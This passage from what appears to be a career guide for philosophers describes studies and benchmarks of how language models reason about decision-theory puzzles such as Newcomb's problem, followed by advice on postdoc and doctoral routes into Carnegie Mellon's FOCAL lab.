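In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Conitzer's coauthor on the agenda, and several colleagues published a study of how language models reason about such problems. They found that models that did better on questions about decision theory were more likely to take one box, according to the forum post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*. Models with higher scores on general tests of ability were also more likely to do so. Better models may have learned more of what one-boxers have written online, so these findings do not show that one-boxing is correct.

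The post's own informal test, from early 2026, covered four American models (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). All seven took one box. Each model gave its "personal" answer, and according to the post, the wording may have influenced the results.

One-boxing on the standard problem is also weak evidence of which theory a model follows. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, evidential theory favors one box by $979,000, while causal theory favors two boxes by only $1,000. A model that was unsure which theory was right and maximized expected money across both would take one box even if it gave evidential theory only about a 0.1 percent chance. Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics, had already made the general point and suggested putting $1,001 in the closed box instead of $1 million.

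When the models considered that version, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen declined to answer. The post suggests that a model which switches was not reasoning from principle. But evidential theory itself recommends switching unless the predictor is almost perfect. If the closed box may contain *M* dollars, the theory recommends taking it alone only when the predictor's accuracy is above

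1/2 + 500/*M*

That is 50.05 percent for a million dollars and 99.95 percent for $1,001. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated that one box was worth about $990 and two boxes about $1,010. Given those figures, taking two boxes is right under both theories. DeepSeek did so, but Grok took one.

The post also tested the models on the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner would abstain, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. The six models that answered all chose to smoke. The post concludes that the models come closest to functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that a predictor or a copy may also be running. This theory recommends taking one box in the standard Newcomb problem and smoking in the smoking lesion. But more careful versions of evidential theory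 can also recommend smoking, and these puzzles are so well known that a model could be repeating a popular answer.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that is a better test because most of them are new. Of these, 407 test ability and 130 measure attitude. Whether to take one box is a question of attitude because experts disagree, whereas what evidential theory recommends in the $1,001 version has a correct answer. Guessing would score 40 percent on the ability questions, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 98 percent of them correctly. Such a model can evidently reason about these problems, but that does not determine how it would act towards a copy of itself.

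Models do less well at judging arguments. In another benchmark, they rate 1,461 arguments on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and their score is the correlation between their ratings and those of experts, times 100. The researchers expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85, because human ratings are noisy, but the best models scored well below that. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model may gain points by matching Cooper's taste. On about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings, and they agreed with one another more than with the models. The score is therefore less likely to measure only one person's opinion, but the raters may still share a school of thought.

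The index combines these two benchmarks with a third that tests consistency, such as whether a model ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91.

Cooper and colleagues want to improve this kind of reasoning because much AI safety work has no quick test of success. Their reason is similar to the Pittsburgh center's, but the nonprofit Redwood Research developed the benchmarks with Anthropic. Oesterheld now works at Redwood, so Carnegie Mellon should get no credit for the benchmarks.

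### Can a philosopher work there?

Computer scientists control most of the usual routes into FOCAL. Doctoral students apply to the Computer Science Department, as Tewolde did. Conitzer supervises Tewolde, who works on algorithmic game theory and machine learning. Conitzer has only an affiliate or courtesy appointment in philosophy, so a prospective student would need to ask whether he can supervise a philosophy dissertation.

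The postdoctoral posts are more open. The lab's 2021 advertisement, ILLC's *Postdoc in Game and Decision Theory for AI, Carnegie Mellon University (USA)*, listed formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, among the fields it wanted and did not require a background in all of them. A philosopher with the right training could have applied, whereas the two postdocs advertised at Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute required a computational doctorate.

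Carnegie Mellon University's *Post Doctoral Fellow* (2022) advertised another post, for work on moral AI, with four hosts, including Conitzer and the Duke philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Either university could employ the postdoc. This was probably the better arrangement for a philosopher who wanted a reference from someone in the discipline.

Publishing is harder to reconcile with a career in philosophy. Conitzer and Oesterheld's agenda appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, while hiring committees in philosophy mostly look for journal articles. Oesterheld wrote about decision theory, a traditional part of philosophy, but his doctorate is in computer science, and he went from assistant director of FOCAL to a nonprofit, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*. One career is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone with a philosopher's skills might move to a nonprofit after a few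 years in such a lab.

The university's Philosophy Department, as well as the lab, makes Pittsburgh attractive. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Applications Open for Philosophy Department Head Position* (2026), the department's founders in 1985 included the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, and rational choice is one of its few research areas. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who surveyed the safety literature, belongs to both that department and one in the computer science school, so joint posts are possible.

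A decision theorist who likes proofs or experiments could do well as a postdoc at FOCAL, particularly with a mentor in the Philosophy Department. A moral philosopher who writes long articles without mathematics would probably be isolated there. The center's name suggests a wider range of philosophy than the lab's, but an applicant should find out who would supervise them and whether papers in philosophy journals would count towards renewal.
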